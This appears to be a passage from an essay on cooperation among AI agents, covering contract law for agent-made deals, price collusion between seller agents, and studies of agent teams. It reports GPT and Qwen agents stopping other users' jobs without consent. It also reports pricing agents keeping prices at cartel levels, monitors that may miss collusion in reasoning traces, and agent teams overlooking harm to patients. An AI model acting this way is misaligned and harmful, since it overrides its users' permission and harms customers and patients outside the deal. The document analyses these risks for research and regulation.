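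In the group orders, one user made a special request, and much of the failure to meet it came from agents ordering too early. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in roughly a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message reached its context. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders and blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these orders met the request, compared with 45.5% in a plain rerun. An agent that asked "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" would also fail if it ordered before it read its messages.

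In the computing environment, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. Adding an agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value raised the results of Claude teams of four and eight above the single agent's. This addition changed the agents' roles and information, so it doesn't show whether asking what "we" should do would have helped.

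A group can also score high while one user loses out. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. A single shared agent might likewise drop a low-priority job for the good of the group. The researcher who submitted it would then have reason to send a separate agent, and if enough researchers did so, the group would return to using separate agents.

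### When an agent's agreement binds its user

Firms with opposed interests will often want separate agents, and those agents will make agreements with each other. The legal parties to these agreements are the users, regardless of which group the agents treat as "we".

The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without an individual's review at the time. Under the Act, a contract isn't invalid solely because such an agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under West Virginia's version of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model statute that most US states have adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms.

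The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, from the United Nations commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL), attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. An optional exception covers cases where the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The model law was the subject of a General Assembly resolution in December 2024 and has legal force only where a country enacts it.

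The exception would probably protect a buyer whose agent agreed to pay $9,900 for the $100 machine, but not one whose agent agreed to pay $99, because the seller can't know that another agent would have bargained harder. Users therefore bear the cost when their agent is too generous but not obviously so.

Firms can also write their own rules in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved, offers optional clauses for this. One combination of clauses lets a user escape an action that departs from the limits or objectives the user set, as long as the user gives prompt notice. A buyer that had set a maximum of $85 could then reject a purchase at $99, but an instruction to "get a good price" would be much harder to rely on.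 Another clause lets the user decide whether to keep an unexpected deal, which protects the user but gives the other side less assurance.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) makes a business responsible for its agent's dealings with consumers as it would be for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

Two agents that both choose Hi without exchanging a message have probably not made a contract, but two that write "we will both deliver by Friday" may have, even if neither expected anyone to enforce it. Text that went unenforced in Huang and colleagues' experiments might be enforced between real firms.

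### Two sellers and their customers

Agents can serve their users faithfully and keep every agreement, yet still harm people who are neither users nor parties to the agreements. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them $5 a unit, and each can charge $7 or $8. Each of 100 customers wants one unit; 80 of them value it at $10 and the other 20 at $7.50. Customers buy from the cheaper seller and divide equally if the prices match. The table shows the sellers' profits in dollars.

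| | Charge $8 | Charge $7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge $8** | 120, 120 | 0, 200 |
| **Charge $7** | 200, 0 | 100, 100 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging $8 is the cooperative action. Two agents that reason as a team of sellers will both charge $8, since their joint profit is then $240 instead of $200. A contract that requires a seller to pay the other more than $100 for undercutting also works, because it makes charging $8 the dominant action.

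Either way, the sellers gain $40 between them and the customers lose $90. Eighty customers pay an extra dollar, and the other 20 give up a purchase that would have left each of them 50 cents better off. If the group included the customers, its total would be $450 when at least one seller charged $7 and $400 when both charged $8. The same reasoning therefore supports different prices, depending on whom the agents count as "we".

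Some benchmarks count collusion as success. In CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma, the sellers get the top score when both name the highest price. The GPT-4 agent that found that a $15 penalty was large enough to protect a price agreement was, in effect, helping to run a cartel. Tewolde argues that evaluators should ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it.

### What a regulator can see

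Collusion by contract is easier to prosecute than collusion through "we"-framing. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes agreements between rivals to fix prices using software as "unambiguously illegal". In a 2016 case, two poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Courts won't enforce a cartel, so sellers' agents would need private deposits or a program to hold the money, and these would leave records.

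If the agents settle on $8 without communicating, an investigator may find no agreement. The UK's ban on anticompetitive agreements applies only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice. But the CMA can also open a market investigation, which may let it remedy coordination without showing that the firms reached an understanding.

As with penalties in a contract, the fine must be larger when detection is less likely. Each seller in the example earns $20 more by coordinating than by competing, so the fine must exceed $40 if the regulator catches half of all written agreements, and $400 if it catches one in twenty cases of silent coordination.

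Language models often write out their reasoning, which might make silent coordination easier to catch. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this with nine models in a 300-round pricing game. They scored profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the highest joint profit. With two sellers, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.92. In this two-seller game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.98, GPT-5 0.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.37, while five of the six open models scored below zero. With three sellers, the scores for Sonnet, GPT-5 and Haiku fell to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.19.

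Lee and Park compared the influences that each model described in its reasoning with the statistical patterns in its prices. GPT-5's descriptions matched its prices best, yet it still kept prices high. Sonnet's matched less well, but it stated cooperative intentions and priced accordingly. Lee and Park conclude that regulators can't rely on reading the reasoning alone and need to audit prices. That is sensible, but the subtitle's claim that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion is too strong, because a regulator could have found Sonnet's intentions by reading its reasoning.

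These results don't show that the models were reasoning as a team. The prompts emphasised long-run profit, and in a repeated game a selfish seller may keep its price high to avoid a price war. "We"-framing could make such coordination easier, but it isn't necessary.

Inspecting the prompt and the model isn't enough either. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they set one price each period after seeing the full history, including the rival's prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw only summaries of their own profits and periodically chose a range of prices with probabilities attached.

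A regulator can try to prevent coordination by the same two routes that produce it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices close to cost. Garra (2026) found in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that a warning in the prompt only reduced high prices, while a penalty based on expected damages brought them near the competitive level. Differences in models and wording may explain the disagreement. An instruction is also harder to rely on in practice because the firm that profits from high prices usually writes the prompt.

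### When nobody looks after the outsiders

Agents can fail to protect outsiders even when instructed to. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents were better than single agents at meeting business goals but worse at behaving as their developers intended. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause.

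In the main experiment, a manager agent and eight programming agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. All nine ran on the same Claude model and shared two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both. The share of cases caught by the team's program was lower than a single agent's by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between the team and a single agent, at 3 points, so a more capable model doesn't reliably make a team safer or less safe.

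Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm to patients or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored an estimated 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had done these three things, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The link was weaker in the news task.

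The most dependable remedy was to name one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help, nor did telling every programmer it was personally responsible for safety.

The theory of team reasoning suggests why a shared goal might not be enough. If one thorough check will do and any of eight agents could carry it out, there are eight equally good plans, and an agent told to "do your part" can't tell which part is its own. If each agent independently checked with probability 1/8, then about 34% of the time nobody would check. Naming a lead singles out one plan, as the star singled out one of the 10s. But the lead also had extra authority, and the experiment didn't compare "we" with "I" in the prompts, so it doesn't show that the agents were reasoning as a team, or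 that group-minded language makes agents careless.

The lead has authority over whatever the separate assignments leave open, which resembles residual control in the theory of incomplete contracts. Two firms could write such a role into their contract by naming one agent to test the finished software on behalf of the customers, who are not parties to the contract. That agent would need the right to change both firms' code.
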